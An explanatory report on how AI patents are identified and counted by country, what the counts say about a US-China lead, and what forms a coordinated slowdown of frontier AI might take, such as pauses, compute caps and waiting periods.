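# AI patent counts as a measure of national competition, and whether a coordinated slowdown is feasible

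## What patents record and what a coordinated slowdown would be

A patent is a legal right, limited in time and territory, that lets its owner stop others from using an invention. Patent offices publish patent documents with a date, a technical classification and the applicant's name, so researchers can sort millions of them by year, field and country. Counts of AI patents are now commonly used to compare national strength in AI. China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field.

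People often use figures like this one to argue that neither China nor the United States can risk slowing AI development. They reason that China holds most of the AI patents, so it is ahead or soon will be, and the two countries are therefore in a race.

Each of those steps needs its own evidence. Inferring a lead from the count requires that patents track AI capability, and that they track it about equally well in both countries. Inferring a race from a lead requires evidence that governments and companies watch their rivals and speed up in response, which patent registers don't record. Even a real race shows at most that neither side would slow down alone. Whether both would slow down if each could rely on the other depends on what they would be agreeing to and whether they could check it. A large Chinese lead, if there is one, could also support the opposite conclusion about a slowdown,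 since a country far ahead has more room to slow down than one just behind.

### One invention, from first filing to grant

Today's large language models are based on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google's researchers invented. Google applied for patents on it, and the European Patent Office's register entry for one of the European applications, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), lists the documents that followed.

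Google made its first filing in the United States on 23 May 2017. That day is the invention's priority date, the date of the first filing for an invention. Examiners later ask whether the invention was new as of that date. On 12 June, twenty days afterwards, the researchers made their paper "Attention Is All You Need" public. The order mattered. In many countries an inventor who publishes before filing destroys the novelty of the invention and loses the chance of a valid patent, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns. (WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, is the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and related rights.)

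WIPO's *Introduction to the International Intellectual Property Legal Framework* explains that, under the Paris Convention of 1883, a first filing also gives the applicant a year to file in other member countries and keep the original date, called the priority date. Google filed an international application on 23 May 2018, exactly a year after its first filing. An applicant generally has until 30 months after the priority date to take an international application to particular national or regional offices. Each office decides for itself whether to grant a patent, and none grants a world patent.

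The application became public on 29 November 2018, consistent with the rule in most countries that patent offices publish applications about 18 months after the first filing. Outsiders could not have included it in a patent count before then.

The patent office checks the formalities, searches the "prior art" (everything public before the priority date) and then, in many countries, examines the substance. It asks whether the invention is new, whether it would have been non-obvious to a skilled person (the "inventive step") and whether industry could use it. Applicants can answer objections and narrow their claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent owner may stop others from doing. Some offices don't examine the substance, and others do so only if the applicant asks. The process ends in a grant, a refusal or a withdrawal.

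The United States issued a first patent on the transformer on 22 October 2019, and the European Patent Office followed on 7 December 2022. *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023), the official record for one of the Canadian patents, lists a request for examination on 30 December 2021 and issue on 10 October 2023, more than six years after the first filing. As of mid-2024, the European register listed a published application in China but no grant. Competitors can challenge a granted patent at the patent office or in court, and it lapses early if the owner stops paying the renewal fees. Otherwise it generally runs for 20 years from filing.

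Google meanwhile kept filing patent applications. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the second US patent on the transformer, is a "continuation" of the first, a later application that uses the same description but makes its own claims. Continuations and their foreign equivalents are the main reason a single invention can have many entries in the register.

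| What one counts | Date that decides the year | What the transformer adds, to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Filing date | About 40 |
| Published documents | Publication date | 62, the first in November 2018 |
| Patent grants | Grant date | 23 at eight offices, the first in October 2019 |
| Patent families | Priority date or first publication | 1, in 2017 or 2018 |
| International patent families | Priority date or first publication | 1, in 2017 or 2018 |

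All five rows are correct, but the largest figure is more than sixty times the smallest. The year also depends on which date is used. WIPO's *Industrial Property Statistics Glossary* assigns families to the year of the priority date, which puts the transformer in 2017. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), a study of patents on generative AI, uses the year of earliest publication, which would put it in 2018.

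### Families and international families

A patent family is the set of all applications and patents, in any country, that cover one invention. In practice, compilers identify families by a shared first filing. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) groups a first application with every later one that refers back to the same priority. Counting families is the usual way to correct the inflation in the table, and a good one, but the results depend on how each source classifies a family. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which draws on data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, classes a family as granted if any document in it is a grant, and as an application only if everything in it is still pending. By that rule, the transformer family counted as granted in October 2019 because of a single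 American grant, although European examination continued for another three years.

An international patent family is one with publications in two or more jurisdictions. Analysts read it as a sign of value because the applicant must pay fees at each office, translators, and usually a local agent, and few would do that without some plan to sell or license the invention abroad. The measure therefore reflects the owner's expectation of earning money in a foreign market, which is related to technical merit but distinct from it. A power company that improves its own grid software may have no reason to file abroad, however good the software is. Applicants also often file at home first and add countries later, according to WIPO's study of generative AI, so a recent set of families will look more domestic than it eventually turns out to be.

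### What the right covers, and what it leaves unproved

WIPO describes a patent as a bargain in which the inventor tells the public how the invention works and the state grants a temporary monopoly in return. The monopoly is a right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, and it applies only in the country or region that granted it. In a country where Google has no transformer patent, for example, it cannot use patent law to stop anyone from building transformers. The owner is mostly responsible for enforcing the patent, which means noticing the infringement and going to court.

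An applicant does not need a working product to get a patent. The application must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. An examiner reads the description and compares it with earlier documents, but does not train the network to see how well it performs. In the 2020 transformer patent, Shazeer and colleagues write that the system may translate sentences, transcribe speech or caption images. They add that it may form part of a computer-assisted medical diagnosis system, which would take in data from a patient's electronic record and output a sequence of predicted treatments. The passage is not evidence that Google had built such a diagnosis system, and the law did not require such evidence. The researchers had published results for translation, but a reader learns that from the research paper rather than the patent.

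A patent count also doesn't measure importance. Most patents protect improvements to things that already exist, such as a cheaper or more efficient version of a process. Stanford HAI's examples of AI patents include a Chinese one on predicting how much computing power the services in a server cluster will need, and an American one on mapping which buildings and roads lie in the path of a natural hazard. Both may well be useful, but a count of patent families gives each the same weight as the transformer.

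### China's two routes

"Patent" covers more in China than in the United States. Article 2 of China's Patent Law, as amended in 2020, distinguishes inventions, utility models and designs (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2020). An invention is a new technical solution for a product or process, or for an improvement to one. A utility model concerns the shape or structure of a product, and has a shorter term and a lower bar for inventive step than an invention patent.

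The process for an invention patent in China resembles the one the transformer application went through elsewhere. The Chinese office, CNIPA, makes a preliminary check and publishes the application after 18 months, and the applicant has three years to request a full examination, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The flow charts in the European Patent Office's *Patent granting procedure in China* show that an application with no request for examination counts as withdrawn, and that an applicant who is refused can appeal to a re-examination board and then to the courts in Beijing.

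China examines utility models less thoroughly than invention patents. CNIPA's *Are Chinese patents for invention and patents for utility model subjected to substantive examination?* (2014) said that the office examined inventions for novelty, inventive step and industrial applicability, but gave utility models only a preliminary check of formal requirements. Utility models were examined more fully only if someone later tried to have them declared invalid. Guidelines in force since 20 January 2024 added a preliminary check for inventiveness. Asia IP's *Chinese utility model patents* reports that the process still took an average of only 6.2 months in 2024, against two to three years for an invention patent.

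A method of training a neural network has no shape or structure, so it can only be patented as an invention. A camera housing or a robot gripper that contains AI could be registered as a utility model. Anyone reading a Chinese total therefore has to check whether it includes utility models. WIPO's headline figures for patent applications exclude them. WIPO's *Patents highlights* also warns that what Americans call a "utility patent" is an ordinary, examined invention patent, not a utility model.

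### Forms of a coordinated slowdown

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among rival developers or states to advance frontier AI more slowly than each would alone. Frontier AI means models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A company delaying a model on its own does not count as a coordinated slowdown, nor does a chip shortage that slows the whole industry. Progress under an agreement could still be fast, since it only has to be slower than it would have been otherwise.

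In a *pause*, the bluntest form of slowdown, the parties stop training models more capable than the existing ones, either for a fixed time or until they have met some condition, such as a safety test that everyone accepts. The rule is easy to state but leaves some cases unclear, such as whether further training of an existing model is a breach. A pause also tends to preserve the current ranking of the parties, which gives those who are behind a reason to hold out. Beliefs about who leads, including beliefs based on patent counts, could therefore affect whether a party agrees to one.

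A *cap on training runs* sets a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. For a standard transformer a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens comes to about 9 × 10^25 operations, and would just fit under a cap of 10^26. The attraction is that compute is a physical quantity, tied to chips and electricity. The trouble is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a ceiling that never moves slows progress by less and less. The parties would have to keep lowering it, or accept the drift.

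Under a *waiting period*, developers leave a minimum interval between one generation of models and the next, which gives evaluators time to test existing models. The interval might start when training ends, and until it is over the rule might forbid releasing a successor, or forbid using the new model to help build one. The rule's effect depends heavily on how it defines "generation", because a developer that improves its model a little every week may never produce anything that obviously counts as a new one.

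A *ban on particular research* forbids only one line of work, such as building AI systems that design their own successors with little human involvement. It restricts the parties least and is probably the hardest to monitor, since the forbidden work uses the same staff and computers as the permitted work.

None of these would stop anyone from filing patents. A company could comply with a training cap and still increase its patent count by patenting new uses for its existing models. It could also break the cap without filing any patents.

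The signatories to a slowdown agreement matter as much as its terms. Companies can reach an agreement quickly and make it technically exact, since they know what a training run involves. But it binds only the companies that join, so a newcomer or a holdout can carry on. It may also conflict with competition law, which can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies might need their governments' permission before making an agreement.

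States can bind every developer on their territory, including future ones, and can back the rule with licences and penalties. But no higher authority can enforce the promises states make to one another, and each would have to worry about the other's companies and secret government programmes. The two kinds of agreement can also support each other. A pledge among American developers might hold only if the United States wrote it into law, which it might do only if China did the same.

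## How AI patents are identified and counted by country

Anyone who counts AI patents by country has to decide which patents are about AI, which step in the patent process to count, and which country gets the credit. Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so each team of researchers uses its own definition, and the definitions differ widely. For 2023, one published count of China's granted AI patents is nearly three times another.

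AI patent counts depend on whether they record publications or grants. WIPO counts patent families at publication, including those that never lead to a grant, and found more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025. Stanford HAI counts only families with a grant, and found 131,121 for 2024. Part of the gap comes from the different years and definitions of AI, but a count of publications will usually be larger than a count of grants.

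### Keywords, codes and citations

The cheapest way to find AI patents is to search for words. A researcher lists terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and a program flags every patent whose text contains one of them. Anyone can see afterwards why the program flagged a particular patent. The weakness is vocabulary. In most patents a "transformer" is a piece of electrical equipment, and Google's patents on the neural network of that name don't have the word in their title. (They do have "neural networks", so a sensible list would still catch them.)

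The terms used in patents also change over time. Large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Yet between 2023 and 2025, the number of patent families WIPO classed under large language models rose from 881 to over 14,100, while the number under autoregressive models rose only from 126 to 557. WIPO suspects that applicants have switched to the more popular term. A keyword list from 2020 would miss some of the patents that use the newer term.

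Patent offices also label each document with codes for its subject, mainly to help examiners find earlier inventions. The two main schemes are the International Patent Classification and the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification. The code G06N covers computing based on particular computational models, including neural networks. Because codes don't depend on language, they help in comparing China with the United States. But AI is often one component of an invention that is mainly about something else. Stanford HAI found that Denmark's AI patents cluster under codes for energy and wind power, so a search limited to computing codes would miss many of them.

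Another method identifies AI patents by their citations. Patents list earlier work, including research papers, so a program can flag every patent with a citation link to AI research. This finds inventions that build on the research regardless of how the applicant described them. It also flags some patents that mention a machine-learning paper only in passing, and it misses AI inventions whose patents cite no papers.

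Stanford HAI identifies AI patents by searching for both keywords and codes, according to the appendix to its report. The team started with the European Patent Office's PATSTAT Global database. Software translated titles and abstracts into English, removed filler words and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. AI models proposed keywords, and the team added terms from published lists and synonyms suggested by a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts. Other language models and some manual checks then removed false positives. Separately, the team compiled a list of relevant codes, and it merged the patents that the two searches found.

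The merger catches AI patents that one search alone would miss, but it can also combine the errors of both. The appendix gives neither the method's *precision* (the share of flagged patents that are about AI) nor its *recall* (the share of AI patents that it flags), so a reader can't tell how many of the 131,121 families are about AI. Much of the text was machine-translated from Chinese. If the translation software favours or avoids certain AI terms, China's total will be skewed in a way that the American total is not.

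### Four methods on the same patents

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied four methods of identifying AI patents to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | How it picks out AI patents | Patents flagged | Share of the patents that any method flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | AI terms in the text | 67,187 | 9% |
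| Citations | Citation links to AI research | 178,004 | 24% |
| WIPO's method | Codes, keywords and fields of application | 158,652 | 22% |
| US patent office's method | Machine learning | 595,047 | 81% |

The keyword set contains about 3% of all US patents from those years, and the patent office's set contains about 17%. The methods flagged 735,565 different patents in total, of which 1.36%, or roughly 10,000, appear in every set.

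That figure slightly overstates the disagreement. The keyword search flagged only 9% of the total, so the four methods could not have agreed on more than 9%. It may be fairer to say that about 15% of the keyword patents also appeared in all three of the other sets. That is still very low, since an explicit AI term is about the least controversial sign of an AI patent. The small keyword set is also not the only reason for the low agreement, because any two of the methods overlapped by only around 20% or less.

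The methods also produce different trends. All of them show AI patenting slowing in the 1990s and growing again from about 2010, but in the last years of the data, growth slowed in the citation set and the patent office's set and sped up in the keyword set and WIPO's. A government could therefore conclude that AI invention was accelerating or levelling off, depending on which method it chose. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods.

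Hötte and colleagues do not say which method is most accurate, because there is no agreed definition of AI to judge accuracy by. They compare how strongly each set of patents shows the features of a general-purpose technology such as electricity, namely fast growth, use in many industries and combination with other inventions. The keyword set did best on growth and breadth of use, and the patent office's much larger set showed the features most weakly overall. But they point out that the keywords lean towards deep learning, the branch of AI that was booming at the time, so a keyword search was likely to return a fast-growing set of patents whether or not it was more accurate.

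The study covers only American patents. It shows that the definition of an AI patent can change the count almost ninefold, but not whether a different definition would favor China or the United States.

### The US patent office's dataset and a rival classifier

The largest of the four sets comes from the AI Patent Dataset, which researchers at the US patent office built and later updated. It now covers about 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. The researchers divided AI into eight components: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning, and hardware. For each component, they assembled and hand-labelled a "seed" set of patents that belong to it and an "anti-seed" set of patents that don't. They then trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for processing text that predates the transformer,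 to tell the two apart and ran it on everything else.

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, argue that the result is too inaccurate to rely on. They put the LSTM's precision at 40.5% and its recall at 37.5%, which means that about six in ten of the patents it flags are not about AI, and it misses more than six in ten of those that are. The model's overall accuracy was 87%, but they call that figure misleading, because most patents are not about AI and a program can score well by rarely flagging any. These scores imply that about 11% of the patents in the test set were about AI, so a program that flagged none would have been right 89% of the time.

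Fang and colleagues built their own classifier from PatentSBERTa, a transformer-based language model that other researchers had trained on patent text. They trained it further on the patent office's seed and anti-seed patents, with a separate classifier for each component. They used 80% of the labelled patents for training and the other 20% for testing, and they report an overall precision of 97.0% and recall of 91.3% on the test patents. They left evolutionary computation out of their later analysis because its classifier had only 128 training examples and identified none of the AI patents in its test.

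These scores are only roughly comparable. The 40.5% and 37.5% are for the first version of the patent office's model. According to Fang and colleagues, the dataset's update did not include test scores, so the quality of the current version is unknown. The two models were also tested on different mixes of patents. About 20% of the patents in the newer test were AI, and with that mix the LSTM's precision would have been about 58%. The gap is still very wide, and the newer classifier is almost certainly better at reproducing the labels.

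A high score on held-out patents shows that a classifier has learned to label patents as the patent office's annotators did, but not that their labels are right. If the annotators defined AI too broadly or too narrowly, the classifier will do the same. Fang and colleagues say that the patent office's labelled training data contain significant measurement error, but they use the same data to train and test their own classifier.

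Some of their evidence doesn't depend on those labels. They treated the patents that both models flag as a consensus set and compared it with the patents that only one model flags. Patents flagged only by the new classifier have stronger citation links to the consensus set than patents flagged only by the patent office's model. Their vocabulary is also closer to the consensus set's in every component except natural language processing. This is decent evidence that the new classifier finds real AI patents that the patent office's model missed.

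A poor classifier can still produce a reasonable total, because the number of patents it flags is equal to

true number of AI patents × recall ÷ precision.

For the LSTM, 37.5 ÷ 40.5 is about 93%, so on its own test set it would have flagged nearly the right number of patents, even though most of those it flagged were not AI patents. The total was close because the AI patents it missed were nearly offset by the patents it flagged wrongly. These errors may not offset each other in another year or country, where the mix of patents is different, so a plausible national total is little evidence that the method is accurate.

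### What 97% precision is worth

Precision depends on how common AI patents are in the set being classified. If Fang and colleagues had tested their classifier on 1,000 AI patents and 1,000 others, a recall of 91.3% would mean it found 913 of the AI patents. A precision of 97% would mean it also flagged about 28 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. In a set of 10,000 patents of which 1,000 are AI, the same classifier would still find 913, but it would also flag about 252 of the other 9,000. Its precision would fall to 78% (913 of 1,165), even though its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed.

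In general,

precision = (recall × s) ÷ (recall × s + f × (1 − s)),

where s is the share of patents that are really about AI and f is the false-alarm rate.

The actual test was not balanced, which works in the classifier's favour. Of its 2,465 patents, 492 were AI. The published scores correspond to the classifier finding 449 of those and wrongly flagging 14 of the 1,973 others, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. At that rate, precision would be about 93% where 10% of patents are AI, and 72% where 2% are. The second case is plausible because Fang and colleagues counted 3% of Chinese patents as AI in 2014, against 20.5% in 2023. False alarms could therefore make up a much larger share of the early Chinese totals than of the recent ones, which would make China's growth look slower than it was.

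The score of 97% pools the results of separate classifiers, each tested on its own component. The final count includes a patent as AI if any one of seven classifiers flags it, so a mistake by any of them can add a non-AI patent. The vision classifier alone wrongly flagged about 5 of the 203 non-AI patents in its test. If the seven classifiers rarely make the same mistake, together they would wrongly flag about 5% of non-AI patents, the sum of their individual rates, and roughly a fifth of the patents counted as AI for 2023 would be errors.

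The Chinese figures for 2014 suggest that this is too pessimistic. All seven classifiers together flagged only 3% of Chinese patents that year, including real AI patents, so the combined false-alarm rate must have been below 3%. If it stayed below 3%, precision in 2023 was at least about 88%. That is lower than 97% but good enough for a national total. The whole estimate is uncertain, however, because it is based on fourteen mistakes in a small test.

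The largest uncertainty concerns China. The classifier was trained on American patents, and Fang and colleagues applied it to the English versions of Chinese abstracts and claims. They had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test it on, so they compared the Chinese patents it flagged with other Chinese patents. The flagged patents had stronger citation links to American AI patents and more similar wording to them. This is consistent with the classifier working in China, but the same pattern would appear if, say, 70% of the flagged patents were about AI and the rest were ordinary software. To find the actual share, someone would have to read a random sample of the flagged Chinese patents.

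### Which country gets the credit

If staff at a South Korean company's laboratory in Beijing invent something, the company might apply for a patent in the United States first but receive its first grant from Japan's patent office. The invention would then count as American by office of first filing, Japanese by granting office, South Korean by applicant and Chinese by inventor. These four rules agree for most patents, as they do for Google's transformer, but they disagree often enough to substantially change the comparison between China and the United States.

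Our World in Data publishes a series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that counts each invention under the patent office where it was first filed. An invention filed at the European Patent Office and then in China counts only for the European office. Our World in Data describes the place of filing as a proxy for where inventors expect to develop, make or sell the invention. Its earlier release, *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025), notes that many patents filed in the United States have inventors from other countries.

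Stanford HAI credits each patent family to the office that published the earliest recorded grant, according to the appendix. One of its charts lists the European Patent Office and WIPO beside countries such as France and India, which would make no sense in a count of inventors. WIPO's presence is still puzzling, because WIPO doesn't grant patents. So "China accounts for 74.2%" means that the Chinese patent office was the first to grant 74.2% of the families, whoever invented them.

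Whether patents are counted by granting office or by the owner's country makes a large difference for the United States. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, reports in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* that American owners received only 47% of the 326,000 patents that the US office granted in 2024. Fang and colleagues, who count by granting office, list the ten largest holders of American AI patents. Five are Japanese or South Korean: Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba. In their Chinese ranking for natural language processing, Microsoft, IBM and Google are all in the top ten.

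NCSES assigns patents to countries by where the inventors live. Like Stanford HAI, it draws on PATSTAT and counts granted families, so its figures are the best available check on Stanford HAI's. For 2024 it counts 109,682 AI families worldwide, of which 82,708 had inventors in China and 7,584 had inventors in the United States. China's share is 75.4%, almost the same as Stanford HAI's 74.2%, but the American share is 6.9%, compared with Stanford HAI's 12.1%. China's lead over the United States is therefore about 11 to 1 in the NCSES count and about 6 to 1 in Stanford HAI's, almost entirely because the American number is smaller. The two counts define AI differently, so the country rule may not explain the whole difference, but one would expect a lower American share under the NCSES rule because foreign companies use the American patent office so heavily.

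India, by contrast, has about 530 AI families in Stanford HAI's count for 2024 but 954 in NCSES's *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026), presumably because many Indian engineers work for foreign companies, which get their first patents elsewhere. NCSES includes families with a grant at only one office, so these are not international patent families in the usual sense, despite the title.

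Counts by inventor need a rule for teams that span countries. NCSES splits credit among countries, so a patent family with two inventors in the United States and one in China adds two-thirds to the U.S. total and one-third to China's. WIPO's study would count the same family once for each country, so its national figures add up to more than the world total. WIPO's ranking of patent owners uses the company's home country instead. Under any of these rules, a single owner can greatly affect a country's count. SoftBank alone accounts for most of Japan's recent jump in generative AI patents.

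Counting patents by inventor is a better way to measure where AI research takes place than counting them by office. Counts by office better reflect which markets companies want to protect, and they favour countries with large markets. Inventors also tend to file at their own country's office. At the US office in 2024, according to NCSES, American inventors received 11,994 AI patents and Chinese inventors 1,998, a lead of 6 to 1 for the United States. China leads by the same ratio in Stanford HAI's count, and the US office ratio is no better as a measure of who is ahead.

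### The headline counts side by side

The table shows the main counts with the choices behind them. A dash means that the count has no headline figure for that cell.

| Source | Event and year | What qualifies as AI | Country rule | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Families granted, 2024 | Keywords and codes | Office of earliest grant | 131,121 | 74.2% (about 98,000) | 12.1% (about 15,900) |
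| NCSES | Families granted, 2024 | A technology category linked to codes | Inventors' residence | 109,682 | 82,708 | 7,584 |
| Fang and colleagues | Individual patents granted, 2023 | Trained classifier, seven components | Granting office | — | 183,302 | 48,197 |
| WIPO, all AI | Families published, 2025 | WIPO's AI search | Inventors' location | Over 435,000 | — | — |
| WIPO, generative AI | Families published, 2025 | Generative AI only | Inventors' location | 37,808 | — | Over 4,380 |
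| Our World in Data, from CSET | Families by year of first filing, 2016–2021 | AI and its subfields | Office of first filing | — | — | — |

The whole CSET dataset contains over 360,000 families (Our World in Data, 2026), fewer than WIPO counts for 2025 alone. For generative AI, WIPO attributes to China over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025 combined, or about three-quarters. Stanford HAI's American figure, 15,920, comes from the chart in its report. The report's text has 15,290, but only the chart's figure fits a share of 12.1%, so two digits were probably swapped in the text.

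In the table, Fang and colleagues count more AI patents in China than Stanford HAI counts in the whole world, probably because they define AI more broadly. They classify about a fifth of all patents in both countries as AI, and their largest component is planning, not machine learning or language. The difference in years doesn't explain the gap, because Stanford HAI reports growth of 8.2% from 2023 to 2024, which puts its world total for 2023 at about 121,000, even further below Fang and colleagues' 183,302 for China. Patent families probably don't explain much either, because most Chinese applicants file only at home and a typical Chinese family contains a single patent. Any comparison of the two counts should mention the difference in definition.

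Fang and colleagues' figures give China a lead of 3.8 to 1 in 2023, well below the 6 to 1 in Stanford HAI's count. Even 3.8 to 1 may be too high, because their data may be missing some American patents. The data contain 227,499 American patents of all kinds for 2023, but the ownership categories that NCSES lists for that year add up to about 311,800. If patents are missing, and AI is as common among them as among the rest, the United States would have about 66,000 AI patents and China's lead would be less than 3 to 1. All the counts put China ahead in recent totals of new AI patents, by anywhere from about 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

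Growth rates are no more stable. Stanford HAI and NCSES both use PATSTAT, but Stanford HAI's count of AI patents granted worldwide grew by 8.2% from 2023 to 2024, while NCSES's grew by 19.5%. Since 2010, however, Stanford HAI's count has grown more, increasing 34-fold compared with 16-fold for NCSES's. PATSTAT also has gaps. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), the technical documentation for the NCSES figures, includes a table of national patent offices whose records in the database have known problems.

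Reports about these counts often leave out the year, so two figures in circulation for China's share of AI patent grants can look like conflicting estimates. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index put the share at about 70% for 2023, and its 2026 edition put it at 74.2% for 2024.

The other confusion is between a year's new patents and the total built up over time. According to a chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, China "has accumulated 70% of global AI patents", but the 70% is a share of one year's grants. In the one study that allows a comparison of totals, Fang and colleagues found that the US office granted 659,504 AI patents from 2010 to 2023 and the Chinese office 651,629. The Chinese office has granted more each year since 2020, but its total for the whole period was still slightly lower.

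Dividing by population changes the ranking again. According to Stanford HAI, South Korea led the world in 2024 with 14.31 granted AI patents per 100,000 people, about twice China's 6.95 and three times the United States' 4.68. (The report's text misprints South Korea's figure as a percentage.) Stanford HAI counts by office, so some of these patents may belong to foreign companies, but South Korea still comes first when the NCSES figures for inventors are divided by population, with about 12 per 100,000, compared with 6 for China, 5 for Japan and 2 for the United States. Luxembourg is second in Stanford HAI's ranking, at 12.25, but its position is less secure because a country of fewer than 700,000 people needs only about 80 patents to reach that rate.

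## The view that the counts show a real Chinese lead

The simplest explanation for China's lead in new AI patents is that China now invents more. Proponents of this view concede that a count is a crude measure, but they think the lead is too large and consistent to be an artefact of how researchers count. It is at least about 3 to 1, has lasted for years and appears under several definitions of AI. Proponents include Chinese officials, who are proud of the figures, and American analysts who are alarmed by them.

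### How the figures are used in Beijing and Washington

China's first reported lead was in applications. Li Yuxiao, then deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, announced in November 2020 that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications. The announcement came at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government hosts every year. SCMP's *China tops world in AI patent filings* put the Chinese total for 2019 at more than 110,000.

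China soon took the lead in grants too, and has held it every year since 2020 in the count by Fang and colleagues. By 2022 inventors in China were receiving more than half of the world's granted AI patent families, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators*. In Stanford HAI's count, the American share of grants fell from a peak of 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024.

The most prominent recent statement came in a yearly report that China's National Data Administration released on 29 April 2026 at the Digital China Summit in Fujian province. According to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026), the report found that China had become "the world's largest holder" of AI patents, with 60% of the global total. The word "holder" suggests that the figure counts patents built up over many years, which would explain why it is lower than China's 74.2%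 share of new grants in 2024.

The agency used the figure as a sign of economic progress, alongside the size of China's core AI industry (over 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion) and an index of digital development that had risen 13% in a year. China's official Belt and Road portal also carried the Xinhua story in English, so the claim was meant for foreign readers too. Two weeks earlier, Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) had presented Stanford HAI's report as further confirmation, though it noted that American patents have a higher impact.

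At a briefing in January 2026, China's patent office stressed quality and economic benefits and released fewer figures on quantity than in earlier years, according to Xinhua's *From Volume to Value* (2026). The office now publicises a count of "high-value" patents, which was 2.29 million across all fields at the end of 2025.

U.S. government statisticians report the trend in neutral terms. NCSES's *Indicators*, a publication of the National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress, mentions China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also lists AI among the technologies in which the current administration wants American leadership. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a much plainer warning. It attributes a surge in Chinese research and patents to subsidies and industrial policy,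 and says China's dominance "threatens to erode U.S. leadership across the innovation landscape".

A high count of Chinese AI patents helps both a Chinese agency that wants to show success and an American think tank that wants a stronger industrial policy. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that the count is right, though their motives are no reason to doubt it.

### More patents without a fall in quality

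The best evidence for this view comes from *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (2026), in which the economists Lerner, Narain and colleagues examined the patents themselves. If Chinese applicants had padded the total with trivial inventions, average quality should have dropped as the volume rose, but the economists found no drop.

Lerner and colleagues assembled almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications and concentrated on the technologies that the US Department of Defense calls critical. They compared Chinese and American patents on four measures of quality calculated from the text. A patent typically scores well on measures of this kind if its wording differs from that of earlier documents and resembles that of later ones, because this pattern suggests that the patent introduced something others took up.

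On these measures, Chinese patents did not decline in quality relative to American ones as their numbers rose. Ostertag (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, an ITIF commentary on the study, adds that Chinese patents gained ground on American ones in almost all critical technologies between 2006 and 2021. In several fields they are now closer to the scientific frontier. Ostertag offers this in reply to experts who had seen China's rise as "more of a façade than reality".

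If average quality held steady while the number of patents multiplied, the number of good patents multiplied too. A sceptic therefore has to show that the measures of quality are wrong. Pointing out that many Chinese patents are weak isn't enough, because many American patents are weak too.

Other findings in the study fit a real expansion. Chinese patenting rises and falls with other indicators of innovation. Private firms filed more than half of the critical-technology patents, universities 27%, and state-owned firms and government bodies only 4%. Fewer than one in ten of the patents involved an inventor with American training or experience, which suggests that the boom does not depend on such people. Lerner, quoted in Fortune (2026), points to the popularity of Chinese AI models as a sign that the boom is "bearing fruit".

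This evidence has two weaknesses. AI is only one of the technologies on the Pentagon's list, so an average across the list may hide a different result for AI. Text measures can also count fashion as influence. If thousands of Chinese applicants describe similar inventions in similar words, an early patent will look influential because many later documents resemble it, even if none of their inventors learned from it. The size of this effect depends on which later documents the researchers compare, and a large number of near-copies would most raise the scores of the country that produced them.

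### What the stock market adds

Fang and colleagues looked for evidence of the patents' value outside the patent documents. They reasoned that investors should take little notice of AI patents if firms obtain them mainly to collect subsidies. They estimated what patents are worth to listed companies, using a method that the economist Leonid Kogan and colleagues developed for American firms.

The method starts from the company's share price in a narrow window around the day of the grant. Researchers subtract the movement of the market as a whole, estimate how much of the remaining gain is due to the patent and how much is noise, and convert the result into money:

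value of one patent ≈ (gain credited to the patents × company's market value) ÷ number of patents granted to the company that day.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives five patents on one day, and the researchers attribute a 0.1% gain in its value to them. The patents are then worth $10 million together, or $2 million each. The researchers scale this figure up because investors usually expect a grant, so the share price already reflects part of the patents' value.

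Fang and colleagues found that the average AI patent was more valuable than the average patent in other fields, in both countries and across all seven AI components they studied. In the United States, the premium was largest in machine learning, planning and language processing. In China, it was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision. They conclude that it is hard to argue that subsidies alone explain Chinese AI patents, at least for listed firms.

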